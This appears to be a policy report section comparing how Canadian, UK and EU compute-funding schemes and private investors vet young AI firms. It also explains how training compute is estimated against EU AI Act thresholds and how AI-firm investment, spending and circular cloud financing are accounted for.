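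### Canadian firms younger than two years

A one-year-old company can meet every eligibility rule and still be unable to complete the application, because it has at most one annual financial statement. ISED's guide for applicants lists no exception. The fund is accepting proposals in health and life sciences until 4 January 2027. If the document list is unchanged, a firm with calendar-year accounts would need statements for 2024 and 2025. A drug-discovery startup founded in February 2025 would have only the 2025 statement, even if it had completed a Series A round and signed a contract for chips.

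Such a firm should ask ISED before it applies. It could offer its one set of accounts along with monthly management figures and bank statements. The department's rule on missing information might help. If officials request extra information, applicants get up to five business days to supply it, and if ISED still can't obtain it, the assessment goes ahead on the information available. But that rule seems to be about additional material, and a missing mandatory document could just as easily end the application.

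The firm could also join a consortium with an older company as the lead applicant. The lead company would sign the funding agreement and be solely responsible for meeting the agreement's objectives, so it would probably want a say in how the startup uses the computing time.

Ending the first financial year early would also help. A company founded in October 2024 that closed its books that December would have two sets of statements 15 months after its founding. The first would cover only three months, though, and an official might not accept it as an annual statement.

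Waiting for the second set is expensive because the fund normally covers only costs incurred after the agreement is signed. A firm that spends $200,000 a month on eligible computing and waits a year gives up as much as $1.9 million in funding at the 80% rate.

ISED may also learn little from old accounts. The first call closed on 31 July 2025, and the department hoped to decide within 60 to 90 business days. It announced the first 44 projects on 12 May 2026 in *Government of Canada supports 44 Canadian companies using AI to transform industries* (2026), and said that more offers would follow as it finished its assessments. It announced the next 45 in late November. Some firms may have learned of their awards well before the announcement, but the latest accounts a firm could have sent with its application might have ended in December 2024, almost two years before the second group became public.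 By then, the credit check and the compute contract are probably better guides to a fast-growing AI company's finances.

### Supercomputer time in the UK

A British company without accounts can get public computing time. The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is the UK's group of public AI supercomputers, and its Rapid Access route gives small and medium-sized businesses up to 20,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, equivalent to about nine GPUs running day and night. Under the *AIRR Rapid Access route* (2025) rules from UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, the applicant must be a UK-registered business with a Companies House number. A company has this number from the day it is incorporated.

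UKRI makes the lead applicant responsible for the accuracy of everything in the application. A member of the team that runs the scheme gives the application a light review, and the aim is to provide access within two months. The applicant states its project costs and the subsidies it has already received. Nobody scores this information, but the reviewer considers whether it raises concerns.

The cost figure affects how much computing time a company can have, because UK subsidy rules limit the share of a project that the state may support. For a micro or small company, computing time can make up at most 70% of eligible project costs for a feasibility study or industrial research, and at most 45% for experimental development, which is closer to a finished product. The company has to fund the rest.

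At an assumed £2 per hour, 20,000 GPU-hours are worth £40,000. A small company doing experimental development would need total project costs of about £89,000, including £49,000 of its own money. If it described the same work as industrial research, it would need to contribute only about £17,000. An applicant can therefore gain by overstating its costs or by labelling its work industrial research, and it initially supplies both the cost figures and the label itself. UKRI's guidance does not require invoices or a later report on these costs, though the terms of the award might.

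Company size also affects the limit, which is ten percentage points lower for a medium-sized business than for a small one. UKRI refers applicants to the UK's company accounts guidance for the size definitions, or to a European Commission recommendation of May 2003 in the few cases where EU state aid rules still apply. For a company in its first year, UKRI has to start from the size the company declares.

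This light approach seems reasonable for small awards. If a firm obtained £40,000 of computing time with a false cost figure, the loss would be modest, and a full audit could easily cost more than UKRI would save. However, one organisation can apply as often as it likes, so the total loss could grow.

UKRI is more careful with larger awards. Its Innovator route, which closed to applications in January 2026, offered 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours for use within six months. Two expert reviewers assessed each proposal, and UKRI used partial randomisation to choose among the competitive ones. According to UKRI's *AIRR Innovator route* (2025), applicants should already have used a smaller award under the Gateway route, which gives up to 10,000 GPU-hours. For applicants who had not, the first month was a trial, and UKRI would release the full award only once they had proved that their intended use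 was feasible and could scale up.

A trial like this suits a firm with no history. A startup can easily claim that its team knows how to train models on hundreds of chips, and its accounts would not show whether this is true. A month on a public supercomputer would provide better evidence, and the operator can presumably see how much of the machine the startup used.

Even the largest Innovator award is small by the standards of AI regulation. Its 150,000 GPU-hours would amount to about 2 × 10^24 FLOP if all of them were on H100 chips running at the peak rate Appenzeller gives. That is roughly a fifth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a fiftieth of the American one. A developer near those thresholds must get nearly all its computing power elsewhere, so a regulator could learn little about its total from AIRR's records.

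### The Sovereign AI programme

Sovereign AI, the British government programme that invested in Ineffable Intelligence, also offers startups time on AIRR but checks them differently. Companies that receive equity investment or AIRR time through it undergo due diligence, the investigation an investor makes before committing money, according to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*. The government describes the programme as working like a venture capital fund that invests directly in startups, as quoted in HTN's *500 million fund launched to back early-stage AI companies in the UK* (2026). Small companies must choose between Sovereign AI's compute offer and UKRI's open access call, according to UKRI's *AI open access call*.

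Sovereign AI assesses applicants for AIRR time on their strategic relevance to the UK, their plans for growth, their technical quality and research ambition, and whether they have a "material compute requirement". The last criterion gives a startup a reason to claim that it needs a lot of compute. The programme's public description doesn't explain how Sovereign AI tests that claim, or whether its due diligence covers bank records and past compute bills or only legal matters.

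The stricter approach makes sense because the state has more to lose. It reserves AIRR time under this offer for a small number of companies, and its typical equity investment is probably worth far more than a Rapid Access award. As a shareholder, it also loses money if a company turns out to have less capital or weaker technology than it claimed. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* also describes a planned £250 million of cloud credits. These make a company's finances harder to check, because the company can use a great deal of computing without a matching payment in its bank records.

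Sovereign AI also gives grants for assets such as datasets and automated laboratories, and excludes costs from before the award. Canada normally excludes such costs too. The rule makes a new firm's spending easier to check because, before the spending starts, the funder can tell the firm which records to keep.

### A European tender that expects new companies

The EU is looking for groups of companies to build "AI gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets out the terms. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, will join national governments in buying computing time from the winners. Most bidders will presumably be builders and operators of data centres, but an AI developer can join a group or bid alone.

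EuroHPC prefers bidders to form a special purpose vehicle, a company created for a single project. This company must exist before the tender deadline, but it can be very new. The EU therefore expects to see firms without accounts here, although such firms cause a lot of trouble in Canada.

Each bidder signs a declaration of honour stating that no grounds for exclusion apply to it and that it meets the selection criteria, which include a minimum level of economic and financial capacity. A new company that can't reach that level alone may rely on another company's resources, whatever the legal link between them. EuroHPC will disregard vague promises of support. The backer must sign a commitment letter, and the bidder must provide evidence that the backer has the resources.

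If the bid wins, EuroHPC can require the backer to also sign the contract, or to provide a guarantee that EuroHPC can call on directly if the new company fails to perform. In a joint bid, every member is liable for the whole contract. A startup with €50 million that bid jointly with an energy company and a builder could in principle face a claim for the entire project if both partners failed. It would be safer as a subcontractor, because the main contractor keeps full liability towards EuroHPC.

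The rules on expertise are stricter than those on money. A bidder can count another company's technical skills only if that company will do the work in question. A new company can therefore use a guarantee to meet the financial criteria, but it can't meet the technical criteria by citing the reputation of a partner that won't do the work.

The tender also requires bidders to declare a large amount of compute. A full-scale site must have the capacity of at least 75,000 or 100,000 H100 chips, depending on the category, compared with about 24,000 for JUPITER, the EU's most powerful existing AI facility. The first phase needs 25,000 or 40,000. Bidders can use other chips, converted to H100 equivalents by the tender's method. If a newer chip counted as 2.5 H100s, for example, 30,000 of them would meet the lower full-scale minimum. These figures are only plans at the bidding stage, so EuroHPC can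 assess whether they are credible but can't yet count machines. Dividing the project into phases gives it an early chance to compare the plan with a working site.

The source of a startup's capital can matter as much as the amount. Each bid must name a coordinator that EU member states, their entities or their citizens effectively control. Bidders declare their ownership and upload supporting documents, which a central EU office assesses. A European laboratory that had sold most of its shares to American funds might be unable to serve as coordinator, even if its finances were strong.

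### What private investors check

Private investors often put money into AI firms before any accounts exist, so they must look at other evidence. The Indian business newspaper Mint interviewed several of these investors and their advisers in 2026. Bharat Innovation Fund, a venture capital firm, had screened more than 6,000 AI startups and held deeper discussions with about 300 to 400. Its main challenge was the surge in AI startups, in addition to the new technical knowledge needed to judge them. Its co-founder, Somshubhro Choudhury, said checks had also become harder because investors struggle to tell original products from thin "wrappers", which add little to an AI model that someone else built.

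The fund's partners ask founders to walk them through all their code and explain how their product divides work into tasks, which models it uses and how they trained the system. Technology chiefs from other companies the fund has invested in then test those answers. This process doesn't produce a FLOP figure, but it would probably expose a firm that claimed a large training run when it had actually rented access to another company's model. Few grant offices could copy the method, because they don't have dozens of technology chiefs they can ask for help.

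Rohit Madan leads a Deloitte team that investigates companies before a deal, and has examined more than 30 startups in about two years. He checks whether customers use the product and whether the startup obtained its data lawfully. One startup claimed its AI could carry out tasks on its own, but 850 of its employees were tagging data. A payroll list can be enough to uncover something like this, and even a very young company should have one.

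Investors have also begun to look more closely at the cost of running an AI product once it has customers. This gives them a reason to ask for compute bills, which would help confirm a young firm's spending. But an investor who mainly wants to know whether the product can make a profit may give little attention to whether the firm has categorized each bill correctly.

Siddharth Vishwanath of PwC India said that this kind of work is more common in private equity, where investors usually buy into companies that already have customers and revenue, than in early-stage venture capital. Weak governance turns up "very often" when a private equity investor first examines a company that has already raised funding. About 70–80% of PwC's reports on such AI deals recommend improvements in areas such as governance, privacy and cybersecurity. PwC sells these reviews, so it has some incentive to find problems,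 but the figure suggests that earlier investors overlooked or tolerated many of them.

This weakens Canada's use of a Series A round as a sign of quality. The round is useful proof that somebody was willing to invest, but it often happens before the most thorough checks, so ISED can't assume that the investors verified the startup's past spending or compute use.

Investors who doubt a startup's figures can also offer a lower price, ask for a board seat or pay in instalments, options a public funder usually lacks. ISED pays a share of eligible costs under published rules, so its officials mostly have to accept or reject a claim. But ISED sees actual bills after the firm has incurred the costs, while an investor who pays for shares all at once has to rely on what it found beforehand. Investors also have little reason to publish their findings, so a regulator would normally learn only that the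 investment took place.

### The checks compared

The Canadian row uses the rules of the 2025 call. For private investors, practice varies from deal to deal.

| Scheme | What the firm declares | Proof at entry | Proof at payment | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | Eligibility, expected compute costs, other funding | Two annual financial statements, compute contract, credit check | Claim for bills already paid, which an officer verifies | Loss of funding for missed reports; others depend on the funding agreement |
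| UK AIRR, Rapid Access | Company size, project costs, past subsidies | Companies House number and a light review | No cash payment; up to 20,000 GPU-hours | Depends on the award terms |
| UK AIRR, Innovator | Same, plus a case for the hours requested | Expert review and earlier use of AIRR, or a one-month trial | No cash payment; full hours only after a successful trial | Full award withheld if the trial fails; others depend on the award terms |
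| UK Sovereign AI, equity or AIRR time | Research activity in the UK, growth plans, compute needs | Due diligence, with no public list of checks | No public details | No public details |
| EU gigafactory tender | Eligibility, ownership, planned computing capacity | Declaration of honour, ownership documents, evidence of a backer's resources | Depends on the contracts for computing time | Rejection of the bid; liability for the whole contract, and possibly a call on the backer's guarantee |
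| Private investors | Technology, data sources, customers, running costs | Code walk-through, outside experts, customer checks | Usually none if the investor pays all at once | No deal or a lower price; later claims depend on the contract |

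## How is a training-compute figure calculated, and how far can honest estimates differ?

A developer can calculate its training compute from the chips it used, or from the size of its model and training data. The two results for the same training run usually differ by less than a factor of two, but that can be enough to determine whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Estimates can differ much more when developers disagree about which work counts as training, because creating training data with an AI model can take far more computing than training on it.

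### Calculating from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × training time × utilisation

Suppose a developer runs 4,000 chips for 70 days, and each has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Seventy days are about 6 million seconds, so the chips could perform at most 2.4 × 10^25 operations. The developer multiplies this maximum by the share of peak speed the chips achieved to get the training-compute figure.

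| Utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 × 10^24 | Below |
| 30% | 7.3 × 10^24 | Below |
| 40% | 9.7 × 10^24 | Below |
| 50% | 1.2 × 10^25 | Above |
| 60% | 1.5 × 10^25 | Above |

The run crosses the EU threshold at a utilisation of about 41%. The compute provider's bill would not show whether the run had crossed it, because the bill would list 6.72 million GPU-hours at any utilisation.

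All the rows are realistic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts typical utilisation for language models at 20% to 60%. Utilisation stays below 100% because chips lose time waiting for data to arrive from memory, and some calculations can't start until others have finished.

The European Commission (2025) itself had to assume a utilisation when, in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, it estimated the compute of an image model that took 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100 chips. It assumed 50% and got about 10^23 FLOP, the level above which it normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. At 40%, the result would have been 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, below that level.

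Using the wrong peak speed can cause an even larger error. An H100 has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, according to Erben and colleagues, and roughly twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers. Some chips can also skip half the calculations if the developer has set half of a model's parameters to zero in a regular pattern. Appenzeller's figure of 4 × 10^15 FLOP per second probably assumes both 8-bit numbers and this shortcut. A developer that used his figure for an ordinary 16-bit run would overstate its compute fourfold. The largest award on the UK's Innovator route, 150,000 GPU-hours, comes to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP at the 16-bit peak, compared with 2 × 10^24 using Appenzeller's figure.

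The Commission counts every operation equally, regardless of numerical precision. Therefore, a developer can't reduce its total by switching to 8-bit numbers, though it may finish the run sooner.

### Calculating from the model

The other method needs no information about chips. It works best for a dense transformer, a common type of language model that uses every parameter to process every token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or a piece of one.

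training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Training then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change. This takes about four more operations per parameter, two to pass the error back to the previous layer and two to calculate the parameter's own adjustment.

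A dense model with 160 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the 4,000 chips in the example trained this model in 70 days, their utilisation must have been just under 40%.

The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts, but the error is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. A developer that trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens would need the more detailed calculation.

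For mixture-of-experts models, the calculation should count only the parameters used for each token, because these models contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Suppose a model has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold. Using all the parameters would give 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 15 times too high. The European Commission's formula uses the total number of parameters, but the Commission says that it applies to dense models. A startup that missed this condition could notify the Commission of a model that is well below the threshold.

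### How closely the two methods agree

Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite earlier work that found a maximum difference of a factor of two, but given that standard deviation, the estimates for a few of the 23 models probably differed by more.

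Their proposed solution is to report both estimates and compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If one method gave 8 × 10^24 and the other 1.12 × 10^25, the developer would use about 9.5 × 10^24 and stay below the EU threshold, even though one of its own estimates was above it. (The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. For two estimates this close, the choice changes the result by only about 1%.)

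Reporting both figures can help expose mistakes, but the two are often less independent than they look. Developers commonly work out utilisation by comparing the tokens they process per second with the most their chips could process:

utilisation = (6 × parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

If a developer puts this utilisation figure into the hardware formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two methods then agree automatically, even if the developer has miscounted its chips. A real cross-check needs a utilisation figure from another source, such as measurements of the chips' activity. Those measurements can overstate the compute a developer has to report, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory and the Commission lets developers leave the repeats out.

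For regulation, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about a developer's model and data. But a total for a whole cluster doesn't show what each operation was for, so if a law excludes some kinds of work, the developer needs separate records of them.

### What the Commission asks for

The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, as its *General FAQ* points out, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They let a provider use any method if it believes the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports, but the provider must document its assumptions. A notification should give the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it.

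The European Commission wants providers to make this estimate before the main pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of general data. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, the provider must keep monitoring its actual and expected compute, including after the model's release, and notify the Commission if the total crosses the threshold or is going to.

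A 30% margin is fairly generous for a finished run with good records, but it can be tight for a forecast. If the developer with 4,000 chips expects 40% utilisation over 70 days, its estimate is 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The margin covers actual utilisation between 28% and 52%, but the normal range is 20% to 60%. A firm that has never trained a large model has no records of its own to narrow that range.

Such a firm can avoid much of the problem by estimating compute from the model's planned parameter and token counts. If those are already fixed, higher utilisation shortens the run but barely changes the total compute. The forecast then goes wrong mainly if the firm changes its plan, for example by training for longer because the results are still improving.

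The 30% margin doesn't change the legal threshold of 10^25. A firm could estimate 9.7 × 10^24, be within 30% of the truth and still have a model above the threshold. Under the guidelines, a firm in this position should monitor its compute but need not notify immediately. A cautious firm might notify anyway if its estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, since adding 30% to that figure gives 10^25. Notifying would mean some paperwork and possibly unwanted attention, but failing to notify in time can lead to a fine.

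Forecasts of training compute improve quickly in the last weeks before training. Erben and colleagues say that developers typically run smaller experiments two to six weeks before the main run, and commit the chips for it between a few days and two weeks before. They suggest that developers give notice when they commit the chips, stating the number and type of chips, the expected utilisation, and the shortest and longest planned duration. For a new firm, the experiments may provide the first measured evidence of how efficiently its engineers can use the chips.

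Hardware failures have little effect on utilisation. During the training of Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but by the study's estimate, these failures lost only about 1% of utilisation.

### What counts as training?

Disagreements about what to count mattered less when pre-training used most of the compute. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now also rely heavily on other techniques, and existing rules often miss the compute those techniques use.

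One of these techniques is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked. Another is distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers also use synthetic data, which is data generated by AI models.

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Erben and colleagues, whose study does not represent the Commission's position, count compute used to update the final model's parameters or to produce training material specific to that model. The table shows how the two approaches treat common cases.

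| Work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, and fine-tuning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Attempts that a model generates during reinforcement learning | Seems to count, as private synthetic data | Counts |
| Training a separate model to score those attempts | Does not count | Usually does not count |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded samples | Does not count if other models could reuse the data |
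| Publicly available synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count |
| Training the teacher model for distillation | Does not count | Usually does not count |
| Failed experiments | Do not count | Do not count |
| Merging separately trained models | Compute for all of them counts | Each model's own compute counts, and a shared base counts once |

The biggest disagreement is over private synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses a dense model with 400 billion parameters to generate 5 trillion tokens, and keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, because there is no backward step, so generating the data takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on the 500 billion tokens kept takes only 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer would report 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP under the Commission's rule and 2.1 × 10^23 under the study's, and this factor of 20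 is larger than any plausible mistake about utilisation would produce.

Erben and colleagues exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data because such data resembles human-written text, and an auditor would struggle to tell which model produced it. They also want to treat firms that make their own data the same as firms that buy it. These are reasonable points, but the AI Act's explanatory text lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, as the study acknowledges. A developer that has to comply with EU law should follow the Commission and include this compute.

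Because the Commission's rule excludes the compute used to produce public data, the developer in this example could remove 4 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by publishing the dataset. Few companies would give away valuable data for that reason alone, but one just above the threshold might consider it.

Both approaches count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which seems right. AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to train on it. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of this compute. Language models learn somewhat differently, and the share used to generate attempts varies a lot between techniques.

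The reason for leaving out failed experiments is that they contribute to the final model only through what researchers learn from them. Leaving them out is harder to justify if the figure is meant to measure effort, since a laboratory may spend a great deal on them. It is also one reason a developer's spending can be much higher than its declared training compute would suggest.

If the final run crashes and the developer has to repeat two days of work from the last saved copy, the chips do that work twice, but the model-based formula counts it once. The guidelines don't cover this case. Leaving out the lost work seems consistent with the general rule, since it contributed nothing to the finished model.

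Erben and colleagues would also let developers skip detailed tracking of smaller techniques that together make up less than 20% of total training compute, which would spare a small team some work. But a developer that counted 9 × 10^24 FLOP and left out nearly 20% of its total would have used about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so a firm that close to the threshold shouldn't use the shortcut.

In its *Issue Brief*, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, accepts training compute as a useful stand-in until rules can rely more directly on what models can do. Erben and colleagues built their guidance on the Forum's and agree with most of its measurement advice, but consider it incomplete on the EU's idea of cumulative compute.

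### Building on an existing open model

When a startup builds on an open model, whose parameters are free to download, the compute used to train the original model is usually the largest number in the calculation. EU rules use this figure in two ways.

The compute used to train the original model helps determine whether a startup that modifies it has any duties as a provider. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the startup normally becomes a provider only if its modification uses more than a third of that compute. If the original model is classed as having systemic risk, a startup that exceeds this threshold must also notify the Commission.

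Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the original model's training compute. Erben and colleagues estimate that one step in the training of Tülu 405B, which the research institute AllenAI built on an existing model, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. Training the original model took about 80,000 times as much. A startup that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 405B would have to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to pass the one-third mark, which would take about three months on the 4,000 chips in the earlier example at 40% utilisation. Many startups also keep most of the original parameters fixed, which reduces the computation for each fixed parameter from about six operations per token to four.

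The European Commission says that when a developer starts from existing parameters, the compute used to produce them counts towards the new model's cumulative total. A startup could therefore cross the EU threshold with fairly little training of its own.

Suppose a startup downloads a dense model with 70 billion parameters that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. The original run took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. The startup then generates the synthetic data from the earlier example, trains the model on it, and keeps the data private.

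| What counts | Startup's own compute (FLOP) | Including the original run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates only | 2.1 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^24 |
| Parameter updates and private synthetic data | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 |

The startup has used about 3% of the original compute on the narrow count, so it is not a provider. On the broad count it has used two-thirds, and its model is just above the threshold for systemic risk. The guidelines use the narrow count for ordinary models and the broad one for assessing systemic risk. The original model was below the threshold, so the narrow count seems right for the one-third test here. But this depends on a close reading of a nonbinding document, and the startup would do well to ask the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

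If the original developer never published its compute, a startup can still count the parameters in the files it downloads, so the main unknown is often the number of training tokens. If the startup can't reasonably estimate the original compute, the guidelines provide fixed thresholds to use instead of the one-third test, according to Slaughter and May.

The compute used to generate synthetic data with a closed model is harder to estimate. A startup that pays another company to generate text through an online service knows how many tokens it bought, but usually not how many active parameters the model has. If it guesses 50 billion and the true number is 500 billion, its estimate will be ten times too low. The startup can't find the error in its own chip records, because the computing took place on the other company's hardware. The Commission asks providers to explain their approximations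 when they lack precise information, so the startup should at least report the number of tokens and the model size it assumed.

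## What counts as investment, spending or revenue?

In announcements about new AI developers, "investment" can mean money investors have promised, money they have paid, or money the company plans to spend over several years. Revenue can be unclear too, because startups often quote a yearly figure they haven't earned yet.

### One funding round, five figures

Suppose an invented company, Specimen AI, announces a $1 billion funding round on 1 January. Venture funds pay $500 million in cash immediately and promise another $300 million if Specimen's first model passes agreed tests. A cloud company contributes the other $200 million as credits for its own chips.

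During the year, Specimen signs a three-year, $600 million contract with a second compute provider and pays the first $100 million. It also buys chips for $150 million on 1 July, spends $60 million on salaries and other costs, and uses $80 million of its credits. It has no customers, and its model hasn't been run on the tests yet.

| Figure on 31 December | Amount | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
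| Money pledged | $1 billion | Everything in the announcement |
| Money received | $700 million | $500 million in cash and $200 million in credits |
| Money committed under contract | $500 million | The unpaid part of the compute contract |
| Money spent | $390 million | $310 million in cash and $80 million in credits |
| Assets owned | $445 million | $190 million in cash, $120 million in credits, and chips with a book value of $135 million |

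Specimen could truthfully quote any of these figures, but adding them together would be a mistake. Spending and assets total $835 million, $135 million more than the company received, because the chips are counted in both. The table also shows that Specimen owes $500 million for computing time and has $190 million in cash, a risk that isn't apparent from the headline. Even if it passes the tests and receives the other $300 million, it will be $10 million short before paying any salaries.

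In October 2026, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before offering shares to the public, gave outsiders detailed figures of the same kinds for a large developer. Amazon had invested about $18 billion and promised up to $15 billion more under certain conditions, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Anthropic had committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $269 billion in total, whether or not it uses the capacity. It spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

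Even the committed figure depends on which contracts it includes. In *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, Muppidi and Hirsch give a total of up to $807 billion, which includes a deal to rent computing power from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic can cancel that deal from 2027 with 90 days' notice.

Subtracting the cash a company has left from the amount it raised can also give the wrong figure for its spending. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that Anthropic has spent very little, because it raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. But the company spent almost $10 billion on compute in six months, and customers' payments replaced much of the cash. The subtraction works for Specimen because it has no revenue or debt. It received $500 million in cash and has $190 million left, so it must have paid out $310 million.

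### How accountants treat the hard cases

Under ordinary accounting rules, a firm generally records revenue when it delivers something to a customer, and an expense when it uses something up. The table shows how these rules apply to arrangements common among AI developers.

| Arrangement | When it starts | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud credits in return for shares | Neither income nor spending; the credits are an asset, like a prepaid bill | An expense as the firm uses them |
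| Short-term chip rental | Neither, unless the firm pays in advance, which creates an asset | An expense for each period of use |
| Chip purchase | Cash spending, but an asset in the accounts | An expense spread over the chips' useful life |
| Equipment from a parent company, free or in return for shares | Neither; the equipment is a contribution of capital | An expense spread over its remaining life |
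| Engineers on loan from a partner | Neither | An expense if the partner charges for them; often no entry if it doesn't |
| Long-term compute contract | Usually neither, though a large commitment belongs in the notes to the accounts | An expense as the provider makes the capacity available |

Cloud credits are hard to value. Specimen's credits are worth $200 million at the provider's list prices, but large customers rarely pay list prices. Google has publicly offered discounts of around 56% on some AI computing to customers who commit for three years. If Specimen could have bought the same chip time at that discount, it would have paid $88 million. Accountants try to record the fair value of what the parties exchanged, so Specimen's accounts might show a funding round of $888 million instead of $1 billion.

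The accounting also depends on who gives the credits. If a provider gives free credits to attract customers and gets no shares in return, the startup usually simply has a lower bill. A government award of computing time may count as a grant, which a firm can sometimes record as income.

A developer's balance sheet can include a lot of computing equipment that the developer rents rather than owns. A contract that gives a firm control of particular machines for more than a year is normally a lease, and the firm has to record both an asset and a debt when the lease begins. Tom's Hardware mentions that Anthropic has five-year leases for TPUs, Google's AI chips. However, the FRONTIER Act's spending test, which covers amounts "paid or incurred", doesn't follow a firm's accounts.

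When a new AI developer gets equipment from an affiliate, past spending can look like new investment. Suppose a technology group bought chips for $100 million two years ago and now moves them to a new AI subsidiary. After two years of a five-year life, their book value is $60 million. Under US accounting rules, the subsidiary generally records them at that value, while international rules allow more choice. If the subsidiary announces a $100 million investment in AI, the purchase was real, but nobody has put in any money this year. If it pays its parent $100 million for the chips, it can correctly report that as its own spending, but the group as a whole has spent nothing new, so the group's consolidated accounts would cancel out the sale.

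Shared staff can make a developer's spending look too low. Twenty engineers who cost $500,000 a year each would add $10 million to a startup's annual costs if it employed them. If an independent partner lends them for free, that cost may never appear in the startup's books. If a major shareholder pays a company's costs, however, US rules generally require the company to record the expense and treat the payment as a contribution of capital.

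Losses are an especially poor guide to spending. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but that $72.4 billion of it came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules required the company to record the increase as a loss even though no cash left it. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes this charge, was $693 million.

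Accounts also don't always show what a firm spent on development. Tom's Hardware calculated that Anthropic's $8.95 billion compute bill included $2.38 billion for serving paying customers, up to $640 million for free access, and at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. Anthropic runs all of this on the same pool of chips and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the split, even though it would matter a great deal to a firm close to a development-spending threshold.

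### Circular financing

In circular financing, an investor gets money back as payment for its own products. Suppose the cloud company had invested $200 million in cash in Specimen, on condition that Specimen spend $150 million of it on the investor's cloud. The investor would own $200 million of shares and later report $150 million of revenue. Specimen would have raised $200 million but could choose how to spend only $50 million. Both companies' accounts could be correct. The investor's net cash cost would be $50 million plus the cost of supplying the computing.

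*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, examines three large partnerships. The figures below come from public reports that the staff collected, and predate the much larger commitments in Anthropic's filing.

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to spend on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
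| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, without any commitment tied to Amazon's latest $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Anthropic had thus promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. One of the cloud companies had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investments and its cloud contracts. But FTC staff found internal documents suggesting that more than one of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. According to another document, if the developer couldn't pay, the cloud company could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

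The staff also found that some partner discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, but did not know how they compared with discounts in other private deals. At least one partnership allowed the companies to exchange employees, who could spend most of their time working with the other company. An AI developer can therefore receive cash, discounted computing and skilled labour from the same investor, and a figure for capital raised may include only the cash.

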